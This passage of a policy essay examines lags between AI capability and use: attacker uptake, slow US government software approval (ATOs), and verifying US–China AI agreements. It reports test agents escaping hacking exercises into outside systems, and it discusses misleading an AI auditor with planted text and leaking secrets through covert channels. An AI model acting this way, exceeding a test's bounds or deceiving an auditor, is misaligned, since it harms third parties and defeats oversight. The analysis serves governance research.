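The network had no human defenders, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Finishing the exercise therefore shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could attack a well-guarded bank. Anthropic also gave only selected organisations access to that model, so attackers couldn't use it freely. The criminals using ARTEX a few months later used cheaper models against neglected systems. This makes it hard to assign one capability date to "cyberattacks", since a model can be able to attack a poorly maintained supplier website a year or more before it can attack a power grid.

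### Why biology has a longer lag

Software costs almost nothing to copy, so an unskilled attacker can use a skilled one's work, and some buy it. Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days in 2025 to commercial surveillance companies, which sell their tools to customers, than to traditional state espionage groups, for the first time since Google began keeping track. Bioterrorism requires hands-on skill, which can't be copied like software.

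*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested how far AI can fill that gap. Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks modelling part of a virology lab's work. They randomly assigned each novice to a group that could consult AI models or one that relied on ordinary internet resources. The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was completing the whole series. About 5.2% of the AI group did so, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference well within chance.

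Only four people in one group and five in the other succeeded, so the trial's estimate is imprecise. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better. The result is compatible with AI nearly doubling the novices' completion rate or reducing it almost to zero. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and a later analysis pooling the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

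The models also date from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then. A trial like this takes months to recruit for, run and analyse, so its results usually describe models that newer ones have already replaced. The trial is fairly good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it is weak evidence either way about the models of late 2026.

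An attacker who gets good instructions from an AI probably still faces three kinds of delay before having a working weapon. The least obvious is acquiring tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and can't fully write down, such as noticing that an experiment is going wrong. AI may shorten this delay by answering questions as they come up, but a novice still has to practise. Materials and equipment also take time to obtain, and suppliers may refuse or report a suspicious order. Finally, an organisation must recruit competent people, pay them and keep them working in secret, often for years.

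### The case of Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was better placed to attempt mass killing than almost any other terrorist group. It had thousands of members, a great deal of money, recruits with scientific training and a leader, Shoko Asahara, who wanted to kill on a large scale. Danzig and colleagues (2011) reconstructed its weapons programmes, partly from interviews with imprisoned members, in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Center for a New American Security.

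The cult began its biological work in 1990. It tried several times to use what it made, but no one is known to have died. Its serious chemical work began in 1993 and led to a nerve-gas attack in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, which killed eight people, and another on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, which killed 13 and injured thousands. The cult therefore took a little over a year to go from serious chemical work to a deadly attack. Its biological programme had run for at least five years without succeeding when the police ended it.

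Sceptics conclude from this that money, scientists and years of effort don't guarantee a working biological weapon, so a chatbot is unlikely to. But some of the cult's errors came from a lack of knowledge, and a competent adviser might have caught them. An AI system may become that adviser. Scientific advice wouldn't have solved the cult's other problems, such as having to hurry the subway attack because it expected a police raid. AI may therefore help an organisation like Aum more than it helps a lone novice, because the organisation already has the laboratory and lacks only the advice.

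### Why attackers can also be slow

Terrorists don't adopt every weapon that becomes available. *Technology Acquisition by Terrorist Groups* (Jackson, 2001) compares them with private companies and argues that obtaining a technology is much easier than learning to use it well enough to change what the group does. A group that already kills with guns and home-made bombs may see little reason to risk trying something new. Consumer drones, which were cheap and required little training, give some idea of the timescale. The first mass-market models designed to carry cameras went on sale around the start of 2013, and nearly four years later, in October 2016, the Islamic State killed two Kurdish fighters with a booby-trapped drone.

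Criminals have their own reason to wait because their old methods still work. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, tricking employees over the phone was the second most common way in, and Kutscher traced the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. Published methods also don't always lead to attacks. Of the flaws disclosed in 2023 that had a published working exploit or demonstration, 72% had no known attacks.

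Attackers' use of AI can also go wrong. In May 2026 Google disclosed the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working zero-day exploit. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the group had planned a mass campaign, but its own errors probably got in the way, and Google alerted the software's maker, which issued a patch. Google later found attackers whose AI tools invented details and even targets. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says successful attacks mostly exploit weaknesses that defenders already knew about and had been slow to fix. He adds that attackers now exploit them much faster and at much greater scale.

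These are good reasons to expect a long lag for the typical attacker. They matter less in cybercrime, where the quickest of many attackers causes the first harm, than for biological weapons, where there are few attackers. ARTEX's users didn't wait for other criminals to be convinced. A stolen customer database is also only a small fraction of the harm that cybercrime could do, while one successful release of a dangerous pathogen could cause most of the harm that anyone fears from biological weapons.

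### Harm that nobody chose

All of these lags apply to attacks that somebody decides to carry out. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which AI agents under test reached the systems of outside organisations that nobody had decided to attack. In the best-known cases, the agents were already trying to break into something because the developers had set them a hacking exercise, which was meant to stay inside the test.

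The lag in such a case can be zero, or even negative if measured from the model's release, because the agent does the harm during testing. No criminal has to hear about a tool, obtain it and learn to use it, which are the steps that slow criminals down. Developers have strong incentives to prevent these accidents, and they can stop a test, whereas nobody can stop a hacking tool that has been copied. Still, the claim that harm needs one willing user slightly understates the risk, since a poorly contained test may be enough.

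## How long does a government take to approve and field an AI tool?

Attackers were using ARTEX within two months of its release, and none of them needed permission. Before a US agency can run new software on a government network, a senior official must formally accept the risk by granting an authorization to operate (ATO). The agency also has to define what it needs, find the money, sign a contract, test the tool and train people to use it.

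Nobody has reliable figures for how long all this takes. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, searched public and internal government records and found no benchmark for the ATO process as a whole or for any stage of it. The only figures are estimates from officials and contractors, who count from different points. Programme managers count from the award of the contract, officials who grant ATOs from the day they receive a complete application, and contractors from the day they are told clearly what the application must contain, which may be long after the contract begins.

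### From a requirement to a contract

Suppose a US agency wants an AI tool that searches satellite images and intelligence reports for signs that another state is breaking an arms-control treaty. The agency first has to write down what the tool must do. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases by four agencies. It found that officials struggled with this step, partly because they had too few data scientists and software engineers to help.

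Skipping the step of defining requirements tends to move the delay to a later step. The Pentagon first funded Maven, a programme that uses AI to analyse imagery, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability quickly. Officials then couldn't hold the suppliers to weekly deliveries because no contract had specified them.

High costs can also stop a project. The Army rejected one proposal for targeting software that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet.

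Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that awarding a contract under the standard federal purchasing rules can take two years, and getting it approved can take up to a year. At that pace, they said, agencies are no longer buying innovation. The same basic rules govern much of what the Pentagon buys, though veterans' services are not national security.

An agency can move faster by placing an order under an existing contract or, if Congress has given it the power, by signing an "other transaction agreement", which is mostly exempt from the standard rules. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements of this kind, each worth up to $200 million, with four AI companies.

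Moving quickly can cause problems, though. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to meet a deadline for one AI tool, and then could not make the supplier test it after the award. For another tool, the agency had not bought the data rights it needed to share the results with other federal and state bodies. Lacking those rights would do more damage with a treaty tool, because its results may be useful only if another government can see them.

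### Getting permission to run the tool

Federal law makes the head of each agency responsible for the security of its systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's technical standards body, supplies the procedure. Once the organisation has set its own rules, the people who want the ATO must:

1. classify the system by the sensitivity of the information it will handle;
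2. choose the security controls, such as encryption or limits on who can log in, that fit this classification;
3. put the controls in place and document them;
4. let an assessor check that they work;
5. send everything to an authorizing official, who accepts the risk or returns the application;
6. monitor the system for as long as it runs.

An authorization to operate (ATO) covers a particular combination of software, users and mission, so another office that wants the same software for a different job needs its own ATO.

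For a new supplier, much of the delay comes before the first of these steps. The supplier has to find an authorizing official who has authority over the mission and time to take on the work, and Carroll found no single directory of these officials. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, each responsible for an area such as aircraft or finance. Many oversee hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff, and they tend to favour established programmes with stable funding. The supplier then has to work out what the official wants. NIST's catalogue contains more than 1,000 controls, and several hundred apply to most military and intelligence systems, but each official cares most about a different subset and rarely writes it down.

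The treaty tool would probably need at least two ATOs. Military officials have no authority over the most sensitive intelligence data, so the intelligence agencies would have to approve the tool under their own rules. Carroll thinks these agencies can move faster than the military because they have flatter organisations and a single process. But the military and the intelligence agencies want different controls and paperwork, so the supplier may do much of the work twice. The supplier's engineers test updates on an unclassified copy of the system, which also needs an ATO.

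AI tools are also harder to test because assessors may not know what to ask for. Some still demand documents about physical hardware from suppliers whose software runs in the cloud, and the forms may require evidence that an AI model cannot produce. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist.

*Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025) draws on 17 interviews that Naval Postgraduate School students conducted with Navy and Air Force personnel in late 2024. The interviewees had little formal training in the process, and most discovered their mistakes only at the final approval. The longest stretch of paperwork is 17 sequential tasks in eMASS, the military's system for tracking compliance.

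| Stage | Estimated duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Awarding a new contract under standard rules | up to 2 years | officials quoted by GAO |
| Waiting for an authorizing official to be free | over a year in one case | Carroll |
| The 17 eMASS tasks | weeks to over 6 months | Porchia and Finkenstadt |
| Whole ATO, expected | 6–18 months, sometimes 24 | Porchia and Finkenstadt |
| Whole ATO, one security firm's 20 projects | up to 36 months | Carroll |
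| Air Force "Fast Track" ATO | as little as 5 weeks | Porchia and Finkenstadt |

These stages overlap, so the rows don't add up to a total. The security firm's figure is a maximum from its internal survey, not an average. More than half of the firm's projects lost time waiting for login credentials or access to an official's website.

Even so, the estimates allow a rough comparison with attackers. If an attacker needs two months and an ATO takes 6 to 18, the coordinating tool needs a head start of 4 to 16 months for both tools to enter use at the same time. If the agency also needs a new contract and can't begin the ATO until it has signed one, the required head start grows to as much as 40 months. With an existing contract and a Fast Track approval, the tool needs no head start. The estimated lag therefore depends far more on the contracting and approval route than on the technology. These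 figures exclude staff training and approvals by other governments.

### Why earlier reforms fell short

Policymakers have been trying to fix the authorization to operate (ATO) process since about 2013 and have made some parts of it much faster. In 2018 Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, obtained a "continuous" ATO, which approves the way a team builds and checks its software so that each new release doesn't need separate approval. The Fast Track route followed in 2019. Some agencies and companies also run pre-approved platforms, and an application built for one can inherit more than 80% of its required controls.

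Most of these reforms help programmes that already have an ATO or whose software fits easily into an approved platform. Carroll argues that almost every claim of an "ATO in a day" comes from a programme that had already built the necessary automation and relationships. Few reforms shorten the months a new supplier spends finding an official and learning the rules, which she considers the largest source of delay for a first ATO. She bases her breakdown of the time on practitioners' accounts and presents it as illustrative, but it is consistent with the estimates, which range from a few weeks to three years.

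Reusing approvals was supposed to solve another part of the problem, but programmes often give up and start a new application. An authorizing official can in principle accept a colleague's assessment of the same software. However, access to the files is so restricted that the official may not know the assessment exists, and the official's office may want other controls and a different format.

The incentives also favour delay. An authorizing official who approves a system that hackers later break into may take the blame, but nobody holds the official to account when a useful system arrives late. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that faulty software had led to civilian deaths while critical fixes were waiting for approval. This is one person's account of one case, but it shows how slow approval can itself cause harm.

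Congress tried to change the incentives in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026. Section 1521 requires the Pentagon to set mandatory timelines for ATOs, explain delays in writing, create a way to appeal delays and report to Congress twice a year. Carroll considers it the only reform so far that directly changes who is accountable for delays, although it is too early to know whether officials will behave differently. Section 1521 doesn't bind the intelligence agencies' authorizing officials, so it could help with only one of the treaty tool's two ATOs.

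There is an unusually strong case for checking a treaty tool carefully, even if this slows approval, because the state it watches has a strong motive to tamper with it. But Carroll's evidence suggests that the present system often causes delay without much scrutiny. She describes assessors who complete checklists for technology they don't understand, and calls the result "compliance theater". She proposes publishing the critical controls in advance, insisting on those, and replacing much of the remaining checklist with continuous simulated attacks by AI agents.

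### Targets and results in 2026

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memoranda on AI and innovation. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's summary for contractors, reports that the strategy memo directs officials to arrange for suppliers' newest models to be in use within 30 days of public release. The memo also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements that don't come from statute, including obstacles to authorizations to operate (ATOs), testing and contracting. Since the ATO system rests on a statute, the board can presumably simplify the process but not abolish it.

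The 30-day figure is a target. Later in the year, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, still said that an ATO can take as long as two years, by which time the software and models are out of date, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. Two years is about 24 times the target. The comparison is a little unfair, because the worst case for a new system may not apply to a new model on a platform that already has approval. The Pentagon probably has the best chance of meeting its target with such models.

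Stanley's office is piloting AI agents that write some of the ATO paperwork, which can run to many pages per application. He hopes this will shorten approvals, but the pilot has not yet shown how much time the agents save. They could plausibly cut the weeks or months spent on eMASS tasks. They would do less to shorten the wait for an authorizing official, and if easier paperwork led to more applications, the queue could get longer.

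The growth of GenAI.mil, which gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models, is more concrete evidence than the targets, though it does not measure the whole delay. Stanley said it had grown from 60,000 users to more than half of the department's 3.3 million people, or over 1.6 million. He described these users as having "touched it", so the count includes people who tried it once as well as those who rely on it daily. Still, the figure suggests that a centrally approved general tool can spread widely without each office buying it separately.

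The other result comes from Dave Raley, who leads Operation Stormbreaker at Marine Corps Community Services, which runs shops, gyms and family programmes for Marines. ExecutiveGov's *Government Leaders Discuss Using AI to Streamline ATO Review* quotes him as saying that the authorizing official now approves an application within 24 hours. The 24 hours exclude the time spent preparing the application. The software also serves a community organisation, where a failure would do much less harm than in a system that judges whether a nuclear-armed rival is cheating.

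The intelligence agencies have been working on something similar, which their chief information officer called an "espresso ATO". It would automatically approve software that meets a minimum set of controls. When he described it, people were still checking the controls by hand, and he hoped to automate the check over the following year.

### Collapse, or a late rush

If these efforts fail, the government might stay slow indefinitely, or only until an emergency makes it hurry. Vaintrob planned for both in "The AI Adoption Gap". She calls the outcome of permanent slowness "state capacity collapse", meaning a federal government too weak to respond to the dangers AI creates. As a precaution, she suggests building substitutes for federal institutions, such as independent auditors or institutions in countries like Britain and the Netherlands. Safety advocates could also work directly with AI companies.

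Vaintrob expects a late rush to adopt AI to be more dangerous than gradual adoption because the systems will be more capable by then. Fewer companies may also be selling them, which would leave the government with less bargaining power. She recommends having teams of AI experts ready to join agencies at short notice, along with tools that already meet the government's requirements.

Preparation outside government avoids only part of the delay. A tool built and tested elsewhere still needs a contract and an ATO when the crisis comes, unless officials waive them. An expert who already has a security clearance, or a tool already approved for a related mission, would save more time than a prototype.

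The events of 2026 look more like the start of a rush than a collapse, at least at the Pentagon. Leaders there are ordering faster adoption and creating a board to clear away the rules. Civilian agencies could still adopt AI more slowly.

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Vaintrob also posted the essay, questioned whether governments should adopt AI faster. The reader argued that policymakers who depend on AI systems may be reluctant to restrict AI because doing so would hurt them. The reader also thought that a lack of willingness prevents good regulation, which better software won't fix, and that Vaintrob had offered only speculation to support the claim that gradual adoption is safer.

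Vaintrob shared the worry about dependence, but argued that a government with no AI capacity would govern AI badly or leave the job to private companies. She thought it would also be easier to influence, especially if it bought everything from one supplier. She thought regulation required both competence and willingness, and that the government was not on track to be competent. She was fairly confident that gradual adoption is safer, but did not explain why.

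Dependence is the most serious objection to coordinating AI. GenAI.mil may make a treaty tool easier to approve, because more officials will understand the technology, but a military that has rebuilt its work around the newest models has more to lose from a treaty that limits them. Vaintrob's reply shows that refusing to adopt AI also has drawbacks, but not which effect is larger. The balance probably depends on what agencies adopt. A tool that helps inspectors check compliance creates much less dependence on ever more powerful models than one that helps commanders plan operations.

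### Whether diplomats get the same fast lanes

The fastest routes mostly serve the military. Of the strategy memo's seven priority projects, three concern fighting, two concern intelligence, and two provide AI for the Pentagon's general work. The project closest to diplomacy, Project Grant, uses AI to strengthen deterrence, persuading rivals that the harm to them from aggression would outweigh the gains. The Barrier Removal Board and the deadlines in Section 1521 also belong to the Pentagon.

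The State Department, which leads most US treaty negotiations, can use some of the general shortcuts for buying and approving AI tools. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, reported agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that other agencies could use. Agencies can also reuse a shared security assessment for unclassified cloud services. These could help diplomats with drafting or research, but classified treaty work needs approvals that the shared assessment doesn't provide. Vaintrob listed the State Department among the agencies where faster adoption mattered most, naming negotiations and treaty enforcement as uses.

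It is unclear how long the department's approvals take. None of the 13 purchases GAO reviewed came from it, and Carroll's evidence is mainly about the military and the intelligence agencies. Diplomats may have one advantage, since a small office with a single mission might deal with fewer authorizing officials than a drone programme that serves three armed services.

Some coordinating AI could also go through the military's faster approval process. Intelligence analysts do much of the monitoring of whether other states keep their treaties, and a tool built to find missile launchers for targeting might also count them for verification. The new mission would need a new authorization to operate (ATO), but the supplier would already know the process and have most of the evidence. This works for monitoring that one state does alone, but a tool that two governments use together needs approval from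 both, and a rival may not want to rely on software that began as an American targeting system.

The need for Beijing's approval limits what American reform can achieve. Carroll reports that China is dramatically expanding the number of non-state companies that supply its military, but that doesn't show how quickly Chinese officials approve software for sensitive use. If Beijing's approvals took longer than Washington's, speeding up Washington's would not bring a shared tool into use any sooner.

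## What must rival states accept before AI can verify an agreement?

Officials in Washington and Beijing can approve a shared verification tool only if they know what equipment will go into their data centres, who made it and what it will reveal to the other side. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) offers a test case in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance any AI training run that uses more than a set amount of computation, and to let the other side monitor it.

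The rule gives each government warning of what the other is building but doesn't limit what either can build. Daley considers this a weaker bargain than a limit but easier to reach. He thinks both governments might want it if each expects the other to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to last. If a lead could become permanent, the leader would have little reason to take part. Daley assumes this shared interest and doesn't try to prove it.

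### From a chip count to a verdict

The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two checks. Monitors must check that the declared uses of AI chips are what their owners claim, and that there are no undeclared uses. The second check is harder, and this rule depends on it because the worst violation is an undeclared run.

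Rival states must first accept a count of their chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describe inspectors doing this by visiting data centres, where they would also set up cameras so that no chips can leave unnoticed. The inspectors would follow chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a developer can spread one training run over many sites.

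*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) suggests that inspectors could identify chips by gluing glitter to them and photographing the pattern. There are millions of AI chips, too many to examine often, so inspectors would check each site thoroughly once, then return for repairs, random checks and "challenge inspections", which the other side can request.

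A laboratory preparing a large training run declares its training plan, meaning the data, algorithms, settings and the model's starting values. Once training begins, monitoring devices on the network between groups of chips keep a full log for the laboratory and send the other government a stream of cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string computed from data. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the data, but any change to the data would produce a different string.

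The laboratory later takes its log to a neutral data centre that the two governments built and guard together, probably in a third country. Software there recomputes the strings to confirm that the log is genuine, checks it against the plan, and may repeat a sample of the training. Both governments receive the result, and the centre deletes the laboratory's data.

The monitors then have to rule out a hidden run. Let H be the number of chip-hours available (one chip working for one hour) and R the number that a run at the threshold needs. A hidden run is impossible on the known chips only if the unexplained chip-hours are fewer than R, so the monitors must account for more than

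1 − R/H

of the total. As an invented example, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If a run at the threshold needs 20 million, the monitors must account for over 72% of the chips' time. With ten such data centres the figure rises to about 97%, and if the run can be spread over three months, to about 99%. Scher and Thiergart warn that this argument is hard to make with most methods of identifying what chips are doing.

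Someone then has to judge the evidence, and Daley proposes a jointly governed technical secretariat that would compare the records with the chip inventories and request access when they didn't match. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. The secretariat would also have to work fast, because if it discovered a training run only after the laboratory had finished and copied the model, the other side would learn of it too late to be warned.

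Harack and colleagues describe one way to prevent this. The chips would encrypt the finished model with two keys, one from each government, and the laboratory couldn't use it until the rival government released its key. This would make cheating much harder, but it would also let a rival hold up a laboratory's most valuable product, and governments may find that harder to accept than the inspections.

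### Why each side suspects equipment the other has handled

Monitoring equipment has to pass two checks. Certification is the host's check that the equipment leaks no secrets, and authentication is the inspector's check that its readings can be trusted. A power meter on a rack of chips, for example, helps the inspector estimate how much computation the chips have done. But Harack and colleagues note that readings taken a thousand times a second can reveal the data a chip is processing, even when the chip encrypts that data. The host would therefore want the meter to report only averages, and the inspector would want proof that the host hadn't adjusted it to read low.

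If American engineers take a Chinese-built meter away to certify it, the Chinese inspectors can't be sure that it still measures accurately when it comes back. If the Chinese inspectors take it away to authenticate it, the Americans can't be sure that it won't leak information. Harack and colleagues conclude that no sequence of separate checks solves this. Engineers from both sides have to test the equipment together, in a facility that both have inspected, and then keep it under joint watch.

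The most advanced chips are hard to verify even with joint testing. They contain tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and the known ways of examining the whole structure destroy the chip. No one can prove that another chip is identical to the one destroyed. Checking a random sample would catch widespread tampering, but one altered chip could be enough to leak secrets.

The monitoring devices could use older, simpler chips, which engineers can examine without destroying them. These chips are slower, and nobody has shown that they can keep up with the traffic in a large data centre. The two governments could also make the devices together, or each could install its own. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of adding a third device from a neutral party and sounding an alarm if the three produced different strings. Only the host's device would keep the underlying data.

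### How ready the parts are

Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within "a few years". Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible even if states need it very soon, but only with a great deal of political will and physical access, because most of the technical methods still need years of research.

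Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three rely on hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress.

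| Part | Estimated readiness | Still to engineer | Still to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips | Immediately (Scher and Thiergart) | Little | Entry to each other's data centres |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Sooner than any other layer (Baker and colleagues) | Little, though effectiveness is uncertain | Protection for people who report on their own government |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology (Scher and Thiergart) | Proof that the limits stop large training runs | Access to install and watch them |
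| Existing security features in AI chips | On some leading chips already (Harack and colleagues) | Defence against a state with physical access | Trust in the chip's maker |
| Monitoring devices outside the chip | Perhaps several months (Harack and colleagues) | Speed, cost and use at scale | Joint design or manufacture |
| Tamper-resistant processor beside each chip | One version in under two years, then fitting (Scher and Thiergart) | Tamper resistance | Permission to attach it |
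| New features inside chips | Several years to spread (Harack and colleagues) | A way to check the finished chip | Cooperation from firms such as NVIDIA and Huawei |
| Neutral data centre | Construction could start now (Harack and colleagues) | Security against state hackers | Location, guards and rights on exit |

The estimate of several months looks optimistic. Harack and colleagues offer it for devices built from mature technology, and they acknowledge that no one knows how difficult, costly or slow it would be to use them at scale. Even the tamper-resistant processor, which Scher and Thiergart consider especially promising, would take up to two years to design and test before anyone attached it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues also say serious work must begin at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before full-scale verification.

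These estimates are informed judgments, and the three reports aren't independent. Scher contributed to the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford and RAND reports. The estimates also count from the start of a serious effort, so a five-year estimate made in 2025 doesn't imply that verification will be ready in 2030 if nobody starts.

### Engineering that needs consent first

In the earlier notation, engineering work determines the capability date, C, and the wait for consent adds to the adoption lag, c. Chip inspections mostly need consent, since inspectors already know how to count equipment and watch doors. A new feature inside an AI chip needs both consent and engineering, because even two governments that fully agreed would have to wait for factories to make the chips and for data centres to replace the old ones.

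The engineering and the politics of a neutral data centre are hard to separate. Harack and colleagues know of no civilian AI data centre that could withstand sustained attack by a capable state, and expect building one to take years of intense effort. Some of that work can start without a treaty, but engineers can't finish a jointly trusted building until two governments have chosen a host country, agreed on guards and decided whether either side may wipe the machines in a crisis. If the engineering takes three years and the negotiations take two, the centre could open after three years if the work overlaps, or after five if the engineers have to wait for the negotiations to end.

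A verification device is good enough for a treaty only if both states trust it. If only one side has built the device, it might measure training runs perfectly, but the other side would have no reason to trust its measurements. Joint experiments between rival laboratories could begin before the treaty and shorten the wait for a device both sides accept.

### AI as the inspector

Checking a threshold rule takes mostly arithmetic, but officials may also want to know whether a declared run matches its description, or whether someone has disguised a large run as many small ones. Finding out may require reading code, training data and internal records. Human experts could do this, but they would remember what they read. Harack and colleagues consider banning these experts from working for any government or major AI company for some years or, in an extreme case, having them live at an isolated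 site. Governments would receive each judgment as a single yes or no, perhaps signaled by a flag visible from outside the building.

An AI auditor could do the same reading, and the operators could then delete its memory. It would run in the neutral data centre using confidential computing, chip features that hide code and data even from the machine's operator. The host would supply its records, and the inspecting government would supply its tests, keeping parts of them secret so that the host couldn't prepare. The chip would prove which program it was running (remote attestation), and the auditor would release only its conclusion. Scher and Thiergart think that an AI system both sides trust could check complex properties without exposing secrets, but that this depends on "favorable developments" in AI.

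The AI auditor's conclusions can only be as reliable as the records it receives. Commitments prove that the records in the neutral centre are the ones the devices logged, but not that the logged work was what it appeared to be. A host could design code and data to look innocent when the monitors rerun part of the work, and Baker and colleagues list detecting this as an unsolved research problem. A host could also plant text in its records to mislead a language model. Human auditors face forged documents too, but a host with a copy of the AI auditor could test thousands of forgeries in private until one worked.

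A second problem is that the AI's answers could leak secrets through hidden channels. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so one answer a day for 30 years would carry at most about 11,000 bits, less than a page of text. Nobody could steal a large model that way, since its weights take up trillions of bits. But a single bit can be valuable if the question is "does this site work for the navy?", so the host would need to approve the questions. A written report like the one Forethought's auditor would produce could leak far more. Information can also escape through the timing of an answer or the last digits of a number that everyone takes to be noise.

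The third problem is proving which code is running. Remote attestation relies on a private key inside the chip, and someone who extracted the key could fake the proof. NVIDIA didn't design confidential computing on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, which is one reason Harack and colleagues want cameras and other sensors around the machines. Even a perfect attestation would show only that the agreed model was running. If one government had trained the model to overlook certain evidence, the other might not find this by reading the code, because a model's behaviour comes mostly from its learned weights. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side test the other's hidden tests, but say the methods for doing so are at an early stage.

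A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, it could show that a run stayed within the rules without an auditor reading anything. But existing methods need an enormous amount of computation for large AI models, and nobody knows whether most questions about AI can be stated in a way that such a proof could answer.

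### Access that reassures also exposes

These precautions respond to an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is rare. As Daley summarises it, a state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when satellites and spies can't establish whether the rival is complying and inspectors must enter places where banned and permitted work happen side by side.

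Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later compared missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and easy to tell apart from civilian buildings, so a rival can count them from outside. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector may learn trade secrets while finding out which. Daley places AI data centres in between. They are big and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve a chatbot, a research project and a military programme. An inspector checking a training run could learn how quickly a country can gather computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory works.

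Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about the physical inspections. An inspector walking through a data centre sees the layout, equipment and cables, which are roughly what the inspection is meant to check. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of much more sensitive missile sites. Governments can also reduce the exposure by keeping AI data centres away from military equipment.

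Military data centres are harder to verify because even their location is secret. Harack and colleagues suggest putting the chips in sealed shipping containers, which both sides would inspect before the owner moved them somewhere undisclosed. The containers would keep transmitting evidence that nobody had opened them. But a rival might find one by causing a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and noting exactly when the container's sensors registered it. Harack and colleagues propose shielding and less precise sensors as partial remedies, and call the idea highly speculative.

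### When better analysis makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better AI can worsen this trade-off, even though a monitor that gets more from less data needs less access. Software that detects a forbidden run can also use the same records to infer other things, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are, especially when an analyst combines the records with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping data. The host must also consider what a rival's future AI will be able to infer from records stored today.

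The host fears those inferences and shares less, which makes the monitor less certain that the host is complying. The monitor then asks for more access, which increases the host's fear. Better analysis restores some of the monitor's certainty but also makes it harder for the host to know how much it is revealing. Domestic opponents of the agreement can cite the remaining doubt to demand stricter checks.

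A simple model shows when Daley's conclusion holds. A deal is possible only if the host will share at least as many records as the monitor needs. Suppose the monitor needs 40 records and the host will share up to 60. Better AI analysis then lets the monitor manage with 20. If the host, fearing the same analysis, will now share only 15, a deal is impossible. If it will still share 45, the room for agreement grows from 20 records to 25. Better AI therefore narrows the room for agreement only when it reduces the number of records the host will share by more than it reduces the number the monitor needs. Nobody has measured either effect.

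Harack and colleagues point out that if a rival's intelligence agencies already know everything an inspection might accidentally reveal, the host loses no secrets by allowing it. AI will probably make those agencies better at working out secrets from public sources, with or without a treaty. That would weaken Daley's loop, although the agencies might need treaty records to make sense of the public sources.

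### Revealing less

The most direct reply is to collect less. Daley calls the goal "filterability", meaning that the system separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the host check what it collected, kept and passed on. He proposes testing in advance how much the records leak after repeated questions and when combined with other data, and limiting how long anyone keeps them. Researchers working on minimal disclosure, which aims to reveal only what a check requires, have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks. Daley doesn't think this shows that a whole treaty system could do the same against a hostile state.

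Some methods don't require states to reveal secrets. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how fast data can move in and out of a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other and a very slow one to everything else. The group could still answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently join a large training run, and inspectors could confirm this without seeing any code. The chips couldn't take part in declared training runs either, so the method suits data centres that only serve finished models.

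Our two governments could combine the approaches by restricting the chips that don't need to train models and using the neutral centre only for those that do. They would then have fewer secrets to protect and fewer chip-hours to explain, but they still wouldn't know whether the threshold made sense. Better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same computation, and some models now gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run. Daley therefore treats the amount of computation as a useful near-term warning sign that the parties would have to revise as the technology changed. Both governments would have to agree to each revision.

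## Does AI mediation need both sides to adopt it?

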